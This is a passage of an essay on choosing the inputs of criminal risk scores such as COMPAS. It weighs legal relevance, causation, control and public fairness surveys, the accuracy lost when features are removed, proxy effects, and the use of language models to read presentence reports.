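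Courts don't always insist on this kind of link. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* points out that courts reject purely statistical evidence in some settings but accept it as sufficient in others, such as lawsuits over harm from toxic substances.

Thomson was writing about liability for past events, but a risk score predicts future ones. A future arrest cannot have caused anything yet, so no feature can be an effect of it, as the witness's memory was an effect of seeing a red taxi. A feature could still help cause the arrest, as the party might have caused the crash, or share a cause with it, as the two crashes did. But no feature comes close to guaranteeing an arrest, as the rearrest rates in New York showed. A judge who uses a risk score is therefore always relying partly on luck, so Thomson's reason for wanting a causal link doesn't carry over to prediction.

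A better reason is that causes are more likely to keep predicting when circumstances change. Suppose that people who read badly struggle to find work and some of them turn to theft. The link between grades and rearrest should then survive a change in policing. If the link existed only because the police patrolled the districts with the worst schools, it would disappear when the patrols moved elsewhere.

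Age is a hard case for a causal test. It predicted rearrest well in New York, but it is odd to say that being 16 causes an arrest. No experiment could change a defendant's age and nothing else about him. It seems more natural to say that many young people are impulsive, go out at night with other young people and have no job to lose, and that these things lead to crime. Under a strict causal test, designers would have to measure these things directly, which is much harder than checking a date of birth.

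Defenders of the test could reply that age starts a causal chain, because people mature as they get older and then offend less. That reading would admit age, which the strict version excludes, but it would also admit race, since race can affect how employers and the police treat someone, and their treatment can affect whether he is arrested. If shared causes also count, grades pass as long as something such as family poverty leads to both bad grades and arrests. Most lasting correlations exist because one thing leads to the other or because something else leads to both, so a test this loose would exclude little except coincidences and quirks in the data.

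### Links that someone can explain

An approving body could require only an explanation of why a feature predicts the outcome. This differs from requiring that the feature be a cause, because real causes can be baffling. Mood, sleep and food all affect what people do, in combinations nobody could guess. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes "inscrutable" models, which are too complicated for a person to follow, from "nonintuitive" ones, which rest on relationships nobody can make sense of. The PSA is easy to follow because it has nine features and a published points table. If one of those features were shoe size, the PSA would be nonintuitive but still easy to follow.

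Selbst and Barocas describe a medical example that is probably the best argument for demanding an explanation. Researchers led by Rich Caruana found that a model trained on hospital records had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Those patients did die less often in the records, because they watched their breathing closely, came to the hospital sooner, and got faster and more focused care. A hospital that used the model to decide which patients could wait would have withheld from patients with asthma the care that was keeping them alive. The researchers noticed the problem because they could see what the model had learned and knew that it made no medical sense.

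Some legal scholars would require employers to explain the statistical links they use in hiring, and some insurance rules have a similar requirement. Pauline Kim discusses a finding that employees who had installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. She thinks hiring on the basis of such a link should be illegal if nobody can explain the link and using it harms a legally protected group. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich imagine a program that picks job applicants by their taste in music, which correlates with both job performance and membership in a protected group. They would have courts presume that the program is using musical taste as a proxy for the group unless the employer can explain why it should matter to the job.

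People can find an explanation for almost any statistical link. An executive at the company behind the browser finding said that installing a different browser shows that someone is an informed consumer who makes active choices. In another well-known case, researchers discovered that a program for telling wolves from huskies in photographs was relying on snow in the background. The link seems easy to understand because wolves live in snowy places, but while writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been in the snow and realized that the explanation would have been just as convincing for huskies. Similarly, poor school grades might go with arrests because both reflect a lack of self-discipline, but if good grades had gone with arrests instead, someone would have said that clever people expect to get away with things.

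Requiring an explanation for a statistical link can also exclude links that are real. Selbst and Barocas ask what a hospital should do if its model linked pneumonia deaths to skin cancer instead of asthma. Doctors would have no ready explanation, but the link could still be real.

An explanation is more useful if someone can test it. If youth accounts for the link between school problems and rearrest in New York, the link should shrink when researchers compare people of the same age. If heavy policing accounts for it, school problems should predict arrests better than they predict the crimes that people admit to in confidential surveys. An approving body could ask developers for results like these instead of a persuasive argument. For cases that intuition can't settle, Selbst and Barocas also suggest making designers document how they built the model, including the options they considered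 and rejected. The record might show whether anyone had tried a reading test in place of the question about grades, or whether that question stayed in because it was already on the form.

A less helpful kind of explanation, proposed by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, tells people the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. A defendant might learn that he would have scored medium instead of high if he had averaged a C in school instead of a D. This is useful to someone who can act on it, but an adult cannot change his school grades, and he still wouldn't know why they count. Selbst and Barocas object that this approach takes the rules as given and shifts responsibility for a bad outcome from the system's designers to the people it judges.

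### Facts about this person

Some judges have rejected group statistics regardless of what explains them. In a 1994 dissent, Justice Coyne of the Minnesota Supreme Court called "statistics concerning the violent behavior of others irrelevant". According to Slobogin, courts in Virginia, Tennessee and Indiana have excluded testimony about the risk a group poses because it was not "individualized" or "particularized". The same view helped Charles Shonubi, the heroin smuggler. The appeals court twice sent his case back for a new sentence, the second time because the data on other smugglers concerned drug trafficking in general and not Shonubi himself.

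Ravid (2026), in *(Re)Individualizing Criminal Law*, warns that risk tools turn the subject of criminal law from an autonomous individual into "merely a predicted object". The philosopher Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, reviews several versions of this concern. Antony Duff's version is that the state should presume people harmless until their own criminal conduct shows otherwise. This is a strong objection to using group statistics on a defendant awaiting trial but, as Jorgensen points out, a much weaker one at sentencing, because by then the court has found that the defendant committed a crime.

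She also argues that confidence can justify harming someone only if it is resilient, meaning that further information would be unlikely to overturn it. Statistics alone rarely meet that standard. In New York, for example, learning that someone with a COMPAS score of 8 was on probation for a traffic offense cut the estimated risk by almost half.

The Supreme Court divided over a related question in *Diaz v. United States* (2024). An expert had testified about whether most couriers who drive drugs across the border know the drugs are in the car. Rule 704 forbids experts to give an opinion about whether a defendant had the mental state the crime requires. The majority allowed the testimony because a statement about most couriers was not "about" this defendant's mental state. The dissenters asked how it could then be relevant to a trial over what this defendant knew.

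Slobogin thinks the majority had the better argument. The dissenters' question has a simple answer under Rule 401, because if most couriers know what they are carrying, it is more likely that any one courier knew, even though the expert has offered no opinion on her. Slobogin adds that nearly all expert knowledge is general in this way. A court that refused to hear about other people would also have to exclude experts on the typical symptoms of schizophrenia, the conditions in which eyewitnesses make mistakes, and the traits that make suspects suggestible under questioning. Judges would then fall back on their own stereotypes, which an expert might have corrected.

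Even a prediction based only on the defendant's own past depends on a generalization. Suppose a psychologist testifies that a man has twice attacked people who insulted him. A judge can conclude that he may do it again only by assuming that people who have reacted violently to insults tend to do so again. Since every prediction about a person relies on information about others, the demand for facts about this person can require, at most, that the general information suit him and that the court look at what the score leaves out.

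*Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Elstner and Potthast, 2026) proposes a way to measure how well a list of features suits someone. Designers would ask each person in a training group, or someone who knows that person well, which facts matter in his or her case. They would keep the facts that at least a certain share of the group named. Setting that share high drops rare facts, which are hard to weigh reliably, but it also drops more of what each person considers important. The designers would therefore set a minimum for how much of what people consider important the list must cover, and choose the most accurate version that meets it. Each new person would learn how well the list fits. If a defendant named four relevant facts and the tool used one of them, he could tell the judge about the other three.

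The researchers have tested the method only on synthetic data. It also assumes that people report honestly, and a defendant facing jail has a strong incentive to name the facts that help him. The method might work better for finding gaps in a tool than for choosing its features.

### Features people can foresee and control

The objection that a teenager could not have known his grades would count against him is about fairness to the person being scored. In 1979, the legal scholar Barbara Underwood wrote that factors beyond a person's control "present the greatest threat to individual autonomy" when officials use them to predict behavior. Jorgensen builds on this. In her view, the right to be treated as an individual is a right to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the law. Other people's crimes do not justify extra costs for someone who happens to resemble them. She would therefore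 allow a feature in criminal justice only on three conditions:

- people can deliberately control it
- the authorities are open about using it, so that people can avoid it or argue against it
- any extra burdens that people can't avoid are outweighed by benefits to the same people

Underwood argued that criminal law should tell people in advance what to avoid and give them a fair chance to avoid it. A score that adds points for age or a bad neighborhood makes life harder for people who have obeyed the law, and they can do little about it. Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, notes that some scores count parental neglect and experiences of domestic violence, and argues that algorithms may treat people as "predestined to commit crime". Underwood also warned against using private choices such as marriage, even when people are free to change them, because penalizing those choices pressures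 people to live differently.

Jorgensen argues that openness about features creates a cheating problem only if a feature is loosely connected to crime and people can easily change it without changing their real risk. Students who practice for the law school admission test also get better at the reasoning that law school requires, so telling them that the test counts does little harm. Similarly, a pupil who works for better grades may improve his prospects. But COMPAS takes a defendant's word for his grades, so he can easily claim a B instead of a D without changing his risk. A court could ask for a school transcript. Jorgensen would not hide the question to prevent cheating, because she thinks criminal justice should almost never use secret proxies.

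The loss of accuracy is a more serious problem. Jorgensen rules out age, gender, race, neighborhood, income, education level, previous contact with the police, and friends' arrest records. She notes that a crude formula using only age and the number of prior convictions has outperformed COMPAS, but her conditions would exclude age from that formula too. She accepts that a tool limited to the remaining features might not predict well enough to be worth using. She thinks this is no great loss for burglary and car theft, because wrongly marking a person as dangerous does more harm than preventing one offense does good. She sees more room for prediction in fraud, wage theft and other white-collar crime, where one offense can have many victims and the suspects can usually bear some extra scrutiny.

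Jorgensen is also wary of letting courts use the forbidden features only to help people, for example by waiving bail for those with low scores, because the benefits would go mostly to people without the marks of disadvantage. Once only marginalized groups suffered the worst harms, there would be less political pressure to help them. She may be right about the politics, but acting on her argument would keep some low-risk people in jail now in the hope of a reform that might never happen.

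Sabera, in *Beyond “Fairness”*, starts from Jorgensen's work and reaches a stricter conclusion. Sabera relies on negative retributivism, the view that the state must never punish people more than they deserve, and argues that it rules out punishment based on prediction. If so, changing the features can't justify using a risk score at sentencing, because a longer sentence for future crimes is undeserved whether the score counts grades or convictions. Jorgensen's position allows a choice between features, so it is more useful to someone designing a tool.

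### School grades and prior convictions

It is unclear whether either grades or prior convictions would pass a strict causal test. Poor grades or a criminal record can keep someone out of work, which may lead to crime. But both may also share causes with later arrests, such as impulsiveness or heavy policing. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to isolate the effect of each feature, which a developer who only wants accurate predictions does not need to do.

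It is easy to explain why both features would be linked with rearrest. People tend to repeat what they have done before, and those who did badly at school have fewer legal ways to earn a living. If the approving body wanted tested explanations, it would have more questions about grades, because youth might account for part of the link between grades and rearrest.

A conviction is a fact about what the defendant did, and a grade is too, at least in part. But in a typical tool, the points for each depend on what happened to other people with the same record. A judge who refused to consider other people's conduct would therefore have to reject both features, along with the rest of the score. If the judge required only that the features be facts about the defendant's own conduct, convictions would be the easiest to accept, even though Rule 404 limits their use at trial.

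People have much more control over whether they are convicted. The law states what it forbids, most people can obey it, and it is widely known that courts treat repeat offenders more harshly. But this control isn't complete, since someone in a heavily patrolled district is more likely to be caught for the same offense. Jorgensen doesn't rule out prior convictions, though she would rule out arrests that led to no conviction, as a form of police contact. COMPAS also falls short of her demand for openness as long as its weights remain secret, whatever features it uses.

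A pupil can study harder, but he can't choose his family and has little say over his school, and nobody warns him that a D might one day raise a risk score. Jorgensen counts a poor educational background among the things people have little real chance of escaping. Control is therefore the only one of these demands that clearly favors convictions over grades, because people had a fairer chance to avoid a conviction. That difference doesn't show how well grades predict rearrest.

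## Which features do people consider relevant and fair?

In the survey that first compared the inputs of risk scores to legal evidence, 71 percent of one group of respondents thought it unfair to use a defendant's education and school behavior in a bail decision, while only 3 percent objected to using the current charges. Researchers call the subject of such judgments "process fairness" because it concerns the inputs to a decision rather than how its outcomes differ across groups. Respondents cited relevance more than any other reason for their ratings, but they seem to have meant something much stricter than relevance under Rule 401.

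### The 2017 survey

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues surveyed 576 people in the United States online in September and October 2017. Of the participants, 196 were experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. The other 380 came from a recruitment firm's panel, which roughly matched the country on gender, education and politics. All participants read that judges in Broward County used a computer program to help decide which defendants to release on bail. They also read that the program used a certain kind of information, and saw one COMPAS question as an example. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that using this information was fair.

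The table shows the Mechanical Turk results. Ratings of 1 to 3 count as unfair and 5 to 7 as fair.

| Feature | Topic of the example question | Unfair | Fair | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | Misdemeanor or felony | 3% | 95% | 6.38 |
| Own criminal history | Parole violations | 3% | 94% | 6.37 |
| Substance abuse | Hard drugs as a juvenile | 24% | 68% | 4.84 |
| Stability of work and housing | Trouble paying bills | 29% | 62% | 4.49 |
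| Personality | Ability to "sweet talk" people | 44% | 46% | 3.87 |
| Criminal attitudes | Whether the hungry may steal | 51% | 40% | 3.63 |
| Neighborhood safety | Crime in the neighborhood | 64% | 30% | 3.14 |
| Criminal history of family and friends | Friends' arrests | 67% | 26% | 2.78 |
| Social life and free time | Feeling left out | 70% | 23% | 2.70 |
| Education and school behavior | High-school grades | 71% | 21% | 2.70 |

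A majority thought five of the ten features were unfair, although none of them records race or gender. Respondents also much preferred questions about work to questions about school. COMPAS adds the two together in its Vocational/Education scale, so a designer who followed these ratings would have to split the scale.

The Mechanical Turk workers were more liberal and better educated than the country as a whole. The panel ranked the features similarly but was more likely to call them fair, so the 71 percent figure may overstate how many Americans object to using education.

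It is also a long way from general agreement. The researchers measured consensus with a formula based on entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are:

consensus = 1 − H / log₂ 3, where H = −Σ p log₂ p

The p's are the shares of people who answered unfair, neutral and fair. The result is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if the answers split evenly three ways. Current charges scored 0.78, education 0.29 and personality 0.14.

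### Relevance and seven other properties

In a pilot survey, the researchers asked people to choose reasons for their ratings from a list of eight properties. People cited relevance in 74 percent of responses. They cited reliability, and whether the feature causes the outcome, in more than 40 percent each. Fewer than 3 percent gave a reason outside the list.

In the main survey, respondents rated every feature on all eight properties, again from 1 to 7. The researchers then used logistic regression, the method behind the PSA's weights, to estimate an odds ratio for each property. This ratio is the factor by which one extra point on that property multiplied the odds that someone would call a feature fair.

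| Property | Statement that respondents rated, in short | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The information is relevant for this decision | 2.47 |
| Causes outcome | The feature can cause a breach of bail | 1.29 |
| Reliability | It is possible to assess the feature reliably | 1.27 |
| Volitionality | The person can change it by choice | 1.18 |
| Caused by group membership | Belonging to a legally protected group can cause it | 1.03 (not significant) |
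| Privacy | The information is private | 0.95 |
| Causes disparity | Using it can harm protected groups | 0.95 (not significant) |
| Vicious cycle | Using it can cause a vicious cycle | 0.84 |

Suppose a respondent has a 20 percent chance of calling a feature fair, or odds of 1 to 4. If she rated its relevance two points higher, her odds would rise by a factor of 2.47², or about 6.1, and her chance would rise to 60 percent. If she instead rated the feature two points higher on "causes outcome", her chance would rise only to 29 percent.

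The formula classified 88 percent of the Mechanical Turk judgments correctly, whereas always guessing "fair" would have been right 57 percent of the time. Since one formula worked for most people, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that respondents weighed the properties in much the same way. But respondents disagreed about which features had the properties, especially about what causes what. The researchers hoped better data could settle some of these disagreements and bring people closer to agreement on fairness.

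That hope is reasonable for causes, but it is less clear that data could settle whether a feature is relevant in the respondents' sense.

### What respondents meant by "relevant"

The statement about relevance is very close in meaning to the question about fairness. A person who thinks school should not affect a bail decision would probably say that the information is neither "relevant for making this decision" nor fair to use, even if he knew that bad students were arrested more often. To the extent that the two items overlap, the odds ratio of 2.47 shows only that people answer similar questions similarly.

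Grgić-Hlača and colleagues ran another pilot survey without the fairness question to check whether asking it changed how people rated the properties. The ratings were nearly the same. This shows that the fairness question did not distort the answers much, but not that respondents took "relevant" and "fair" to mean different things.

*The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains* (Albach 2021), a thesis based on joint work with James Wright, tested what people meant by relevance. Its surveys covered decisions about bail, child protection, hospital care, insurance, loans and unemployment aid, and 2,157 Mechanical Turk workers took part. One group of 485 rated features on the original eight properties. Another group of 585 did the same, but with relevance replaced by the statement that using the information "would increase the accuracy" of the decisions. A third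 group of 592 rated features on only the other seven properties.

A formula using the original properties predicted about 83 percent of the fairness judgments on bail. Relevance alone usually predicted them better than the other seven properties combined, and Albach found the same in the data from 2017. Replacing relevance with accuracy made predictions worse for every kind of decision except hospital care, which suggests that some people had read "relevant" as "fair". But accuracy alone still predicted the judgments better than the other seven properties in most cases. Albach concluded that most respondents had taken "relevant" to mean that a feature would make the decision more accurate, and that this mattered most to their judgments of fairness.

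The conclusion is plausible, but ratings collected at the same time can't show which judgment came first. Someone who already thinks a feature is fair may assume that it is accurate too. Albach cites better evidence from an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and others, in which people rated features as fairer when told that the features improved accuracy. If the same is true of school features, some of the 71 percent might change their minds after seeing the figures from New York, where the scale for school and work problems predicted rearrest better than most others.

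In 2017, respondents rated "education and school behavior", with grades as the example, and Albach calls the feature "level of education", so none of these respondents rated school grades alone. A respondent might accept a suspension for fighting as a sign of risk but reject a D in algebra, or might object to the whole category because of the example. Opposition to grades alone could therefore be higher or lower than 71 percent.

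### Features that predict but still seem irrelevant

Respondents in 2017 had no data on how well each feature predicts, so some may have rejected schooling because they doubted any link with crime. Van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing Perceptions of Fair Predictors for Machine Learning*, removed most of that doubt by showing people charts. They used records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County to plot how the chance of a new crime within two years varied with each of nine features, none about school. They also made up two charts, in which left-handed defendants and tall defendants reoffend more. Ninety Mechanical Turk workers then voted on which of the 11 features a model should include.

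About 93 percent of participants voted to include the number of prior charges, and 87 percent voted to include age. Only 13 percent voted to include the dominant hand, and most rejected height. The researchers had added these two features to check that participants understood the task, and treated the rejections as a good sign. But anyone who believed the charts had a statistical reason to include both features. Under Rule 401, a real difference in reoffending between left-handed and right-handed defendants would make handedness relevant.

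The votes therefore suggest that people want more from a relevant feature than a correlation, perhaps an explanation of the kind some legal scholars would require. But participants may also have voted as they did because they suspected a trick, or because the instructions asked them to remove features likely to bring "unwanted bias" into the model, which are not quite the same as irrelevant features.

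Some participants recognized that a feature can be relevant and still unfair. One called juvenile charges "relevant" but felt "very uncomfortable" using them, because children are not fully responsible for what they do. Another commented when voting on race, "I really hate to include this one, but the chart doesn't lie."

A third of the participants voted alone, and the rest discussed each feature in groups of three. The groups voted to exclude race, but those who worked alone did not. When a group disagreed, its members talked and voted again, and 22 percent of these second votes differed from the first, which suggests that even a short conversation can change people's opinions about a feature. The share was 30 percent in groups with an appointed leader and 15 percent in groups without one.

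Emma Pierson's *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness* (2017) surveyed undergraduates about algorithms used in criminal justice and elsewhere. According to Albach, the students became more favorable to using algorithms to predict reoffending after an hour-long class on the subject.

The way researchers present the information also affects fairness ratings. *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors* (van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 80 people in which ratings changed significantly depending on whether people saw text or a scatterplot. It is therefore risky to quote a percentage from any one survey as the public's view of a feature.

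### Politics and experience of bail hearings

Respondents' politics also affect the results. The current version of *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues, 2020) reports a December 2021 survey on bail in which 329 Americans rated eight features, including the current charge, adult and juvenile records, age, gender and race. On a five-step scale from very liberal to very conservative, each step to the right was associated with a rating 0.236 points higher out of 7, a difference of nearly one point between the two ends.

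But liberals and conservatives ranked the features in almost the same order. They mainly disagreed about how acceptable it was to use such information at all. An approving body would get much the same list of the most objectionable features from either group, but if it excluded every feature with an average rating below 4, it would exclude more if it surveyed liberals.

People who had attended a bail hearing were much less willing to use juvenile records, rating juvenile felonies 0.82 points lower than other respondents did and juvenile misdemeanors 0.70 points lower. They made up only 15 percent of the sample, about 48 people, and the study can't show that attending a hearing changed their minds. Still, they may know something about bail decisions that others don't, and a national poll would include too few of them to affect the result.

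Respondents' age, gender and education made little difference. Albach also found few such effects, but there were exceptions. For instance, accuracy was the best predictor of fairness judgments about hospital care among all respondents, but when white respondents were excluded, whether people thought that a feature caused the outcome was a better predictor.

### Age, sex and race

Asking which features a score should use is different from asking which features matter when comparing two people. The second question comes up when someone checks a score for individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar results, and has to decide what makes two defendants similar. For example, it may be reasonable for a 19-year-old and a 60-year-old with matching criminal records to get different scores.

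In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) showed each of 234 participants 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland with similar criminal records and asked whether it was fair for a model to rate one defendant in a pair as low risk and the other as high risk. A control group saw only the criminal records. The other three groups also saw the defendants' race, age or sex.

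The share of "fair" answers was 54.0 percent in the control group, 55.9 percent among people who also saw race, 58.5 percent among those who also saw age and 54.2 percent among those who also saw sex. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the researchers still concluded that a comparison of defendants should consider age and sex and ignore race.

The researchers' reasons came from law and policy. Courts examine distinctions by race most strictly and distinctions by age least strictly, and rates of violence differ by age and sex. They also imagined the model rating a Black defendant as high risk and an otherwise identical white defendant as low risk. They assumed that almost everyone would call that unfair. A check that counted race as a real difference might treat the two defendants as too different to compare and miss the problem.

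This is a good argument for ignoring race, but it doesn't depend on the experiment. The experiment found no significant effect for any of the three features, so it gives no reason to treat race differently from the other two. A significant effect would also have been hard to interpret. If seeing the defendants' ages had made more people accept different scores, the researchers would have counted that against including age, but it could equally mean that people think age is a good reason for different scores.

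About 92 percent of participants would let a model use criminal history, 35.5 percent age, 17.5 percent sex and 6 percent race. In the 2019 study by van Berkel and colleagues, 87 percent had voted to include age. The two studies differed in participants and wording as well as in the use of charts, so we can't tell how much the charts contributed to the gap.

### Criteria that people write themselves

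In all these studies, researchers chose the features and the questions. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) instead let people write their own tests of fairness. The 18 participants had no training in AI and worked with a model that rated loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. In sessions of about 95 minutes, they looked through the model's 20 features, described what fairness meant to them, and turned their ideas into 47 criteria that a computer could check.

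Nine people wrote criteria that barred features from the model. One criterion ruled out gender, being a foreign worker and having a telephone. Another participant wanted the lender to ignore gender, telephone and the purpose of the loan and look at savings and salary, because only those show whether someone can repay.

Having a telephone is the closest parallel to school grades in this study. Discrimination law doesn't protect people without telephones, so the complaint is only that having one has nothing to do with repaying a loan. As with grades, that complaint could be wrong under Rule 401. Having a telephone would be relevant if people with telephones repaid their loans more often, perhaps because a telephone reflected a steady income.

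Other participants would have let the model keep a feature as long as it had little or no weight. A weight of zero has the same effect on an applicant's score as leaving the feature out, but it still lets the lender collect the information. One participant asked why anyone needed to collect data on gender or foreign workers, except perhaps for statistics. Similarly, staff could record grades solely to offer classes, not to calculate a risk score.

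The study is too small to show how common these views are, and people may judge loans differently from bail. But it shows that people without technical training can state precise rules about inputs when they have time and help, and that they object to some features that discrimination law does not cover.

### What majority opinion can and cannot justify

Records of past defendants are better evidence of whether a feature predicts rearrest than majority opinion is. If most people thought that school had no connection with later arrests, the records from New York suggest that they would be wrong, at least about school and work problems taken together.

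Public opinion should carry more weight on materiality, or what a bail decision should be about, which statistics cannot settle. In a democracy, the public's view on that question is a reason for a legislature to act and for an approving body to ask developers why they need an unpopular feature. Van Berkel and colleagues similarly treat the majority's vote as a measure of social acceptability rather than correctness.

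But a survey is a poor substitute for a legislature's decision. Respondents in 2017 spent a few moments on each feature and did not have to consider what a judge would use instead. They also knew little about how the program worked. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) hypothesizes that people judge a system mainly by their own picture, often incomplete or wrong, of which features it uses and how. Someone who read that a program "will take into account" high-school grades might have imagined that a few bad ones could keep a defendant in jail. Grades are one of twelve questions in one part of the COMPAS recidivism scores, but the weights are secret, so it is hard for anyone to form an accurate picture.

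A majority's approval cannot make a feature acceptable if using it violates someone's rights. Most of the people who voted alone in the 2019 study did not reject race, but that would not help a state defend a score that used it. The risk that a majority will approve such a feature is greater when few respondents belong to the group it would harm. Only 8 percent of Albach's respondents were Black, and Albach suggests that future surveys deliberately recruit more people from minority groups, because algorithms are more likely to harm them.

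## What happens to a model when a feature is removed?

The effect of deleting a question from a risk tool is hard to predict. The model may lose some accuracy. It may also give people much the same scores as before, because the remaining answers contain some of the deleted information.

### How much accuracy is lost?

A model that uses only a person's age and total number of previous convictions can predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS does. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid fitted this model, a logistic regression, to records from Broward County in the 2018 article that started the dispute over COMPAS's 137 inputs. According to Karp, their model was right 66.8 percent of the time, compared with 65.4 percent for COMPAS.

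Other short formulas have predicted as well as longer ones. In a 2014 study of about 25,000 people on parole in California, a scale that used only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests had an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.70 for the COMPAS general recidivism scale. In Virginia, researchers compared an eight-item tool with three fixed facts about each of 16,799 people on probation. They recommended using the three facts, which predicted better and were quicker to collect.

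These comparisons may understate how useful the other questions are. Dressel and Farid tested their formula in the county whose records they had used to build it, whereas many states use COMPAS with only minor adjustments. In *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2022) built models from records in Broward County and Kentucky to predict six types of crime over six months and two years. Models built in one place tended to do worse in the other. Local data could therefore explain the formula's narrow win over COMPAS.

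Wang and colleagues mainly asked whether a model has to be complicated to be accurate. On all 12 prediction problems, models too complex for a person to follow did not do significantly better than models that people can read. Several of the readable models beat both COMPAS and the PSA, and some fit in a table on one page. The results make it hard to defend a secret or complicated formula on accuracy grounds, but they don't show what any one feature contributes.

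Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues ran a more direct test for *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (2016), training 512 logistic regressions on Broward County records, one for every combination of nine features. The most accurate model, which used age, gender and race, was right 68.1 percent of the time. A model with no features, which always predicts the more common outcome, was right 55.6 percent of the time. The models that nearly everyone in their survey found acceptable worked without age, gender or race, and the best of them was right 64.5 percent of the time, making 36 more wrong predictions per 1,000 defendants than the most accurate model. Age probably accounts for most of the difference. When the researchers repeated the exercise for *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), accuracy rose sharply once a model could use age as well as prior offenses,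 and the remaining features added little.

A model seems to lose much less when questions about attitudes and friends are removed. Karp cites a 2013 study of nearly 25,000 people, led by the criminologist Michael Caudy, that compared parts of the LSI-R with the whole tool.

| Part of the LSI-R | AUC, first sample | AUC, second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal history | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Attitudes | 0.58 | 0.50 |
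| Friends | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Family and marriage | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Whole tool | 0.63 | 0.59 |

Criminal history alone did slightly better than the complete questionnaire. Karp gives an example of how extra information can make a prediction worse. In it, 99 of 100 people who reoffended say they love committing crimes, as does 1 of 100 who did not. Half of each group loves vanilla ice cream. The question about crime has an AUC of 0.99 by itself. If a tool gives one point for each "yes", and the two answers are unrelated within each group, the AUC falls to 0.87, because a person who loves only ice cream gets the same total as a person who loves only crime.

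The problem is again equal weighting, as in the LSI-R, and a regression would largely avoid it. So Karp has good evidence that questions about attitudes and friends did not improve the LSI-R as its developers built it, but the answers may still carry information. In New York, the COMPAS scale for criminal associates predicted rearrest to some extent.

None of these studies isolates the effect of school grades. The closest evidence is a 2003 Pennsylvania study, which found that only eight of the LSI-R's 54 items were associated with recidivism. Those eight concerned criminal and arrest history, unstable housing, drug problems and mental health treatment, and none concerned education. Using only those eight made the tool more accurate. But in New York, school and work problems were among the best predictors, so the Pennsylvania result may not hold elsewhere. To isolate the effect of grades,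 researchers would have to fit the same model to the same people with and without the question about grades, then test both versions on new cases.

### When other features replace the deleted one

A feature can also still have influence after it is removed. In an invented group of 1,000 defendants, the rearrest rate is 50 percent for the 400 with poor grades and 30 percent for the other 600. Nothing else about school affects the rate. The tool also records whether defendants left school early and whether they were ever suspended.

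| School record | People with poor grades | People with other grades | Rearrest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left early and suspended | 270 | 30 | 48% |
| One of the two | 80 | 120 | 38% |
| Neither | 50 | 450 | 32% |

If the designers delete grades, the model can use the other two facts to predict them. Someone who left early after a suspension gets an estimated risk of 48 percent, almost the same as the 50 percent that went with poor grades. On average, people with poor grades get an estimate of 44 percent and everyone else gets 34 percent, so deleting grades cuts the gap from 20 points to 10.

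The change also makes some people worse off. The 30 people with decent grades who left early and had a suspension rise from 30 percent to 48 percent, because they resemble people who did badly. The 50 people with poor grades who neither left early nor had a suspension drop from 50 percent to 32 percent.

Whether this is a failure depends on why the designers deleted grades. If they worried that defendants misremember or lie about their grades, a suspension that appears in school records may be a good substitute. If they thought that courts should not hold a person's schooling against him, they would also have to delete the other two facts and, in COMPAS, every other question about school.

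Developers can instead keep grades while fitting the model, then give everyone the same value for grades when calculating scores. In the example, leaving early and suspension would get no weight, because they predict nothing further once the model includes grades, so every defendant would get an estimate of 38 percent. This removes the influence of grades completely. A real tool could still tell defendants apart by its other features. The developers would need the grades of past defendants, but officials could stop collecting them from new ones.

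The same problem arises with race. Researchers call leaving out protected traits, such as race and sex, "fairness through unawareness". Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, point out that this cannot guarantee an end to discrimination, because the remaining features may act as proxies. *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection* (2021) looked for such proxies among five features of 5,334 Black and white defendants in Broward County. The strongest were age and the number of prior offenses, nearly the same two features that Dressel and Farid used to match COMPAS. A designer who removed every strong proxy for race would therefore lose the best predictors.

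### Free text read by a language model

Karp would describe people's needs in prose, as presentence reports already do, instead of turning them into numbers. A judge could then see what a label such as "family problems" refers to. But if a language model read the report and produced a risk score, the prose could reintroduce every feature the designers had removed.

Designers can delete the grades column from a table, but a written report has no such column. It might mention that a man failed most of his classes, left school at 16 and needed help reading a form. Cutting the first fact leaves two strong hints about it, and another report might contain the same information in different words. Even the spelling in a defendant's written statement could reveal something about his schooling.

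If the designers tell the model to ignore schooling, schooling may still affect the score, much as a jury may be influenced by something it has been told to ignore. The model's explanation of a score would not prove that it had followed the instruction, since an explanation can leave out things that affected the result.

Researchers can test a model more easily than a jury, though. They could give it two copies of a report that differ only in whether the man had a D or a B average, and repeat this with several hundred reports. If the scores stayed the same, the stated grade would have no effect. The other hints might still matter, so the researchers would have to change those too. They would have to change the grade and the hints together, because a report in which a man with a B average failed most of his classes makes no sense.

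A safer system would use the language model only to fill in a form with approved facts, such as the number of prior convictions, and would calculate the score from the form with a published formula. Schooling could then affect the score only by changing how the model filled in the form. That is unlikely for a date of birth or a count of convictions, which an official can check, but quite possible for a vague item such as "attitude".

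### Scoring a set of features by public acceptance

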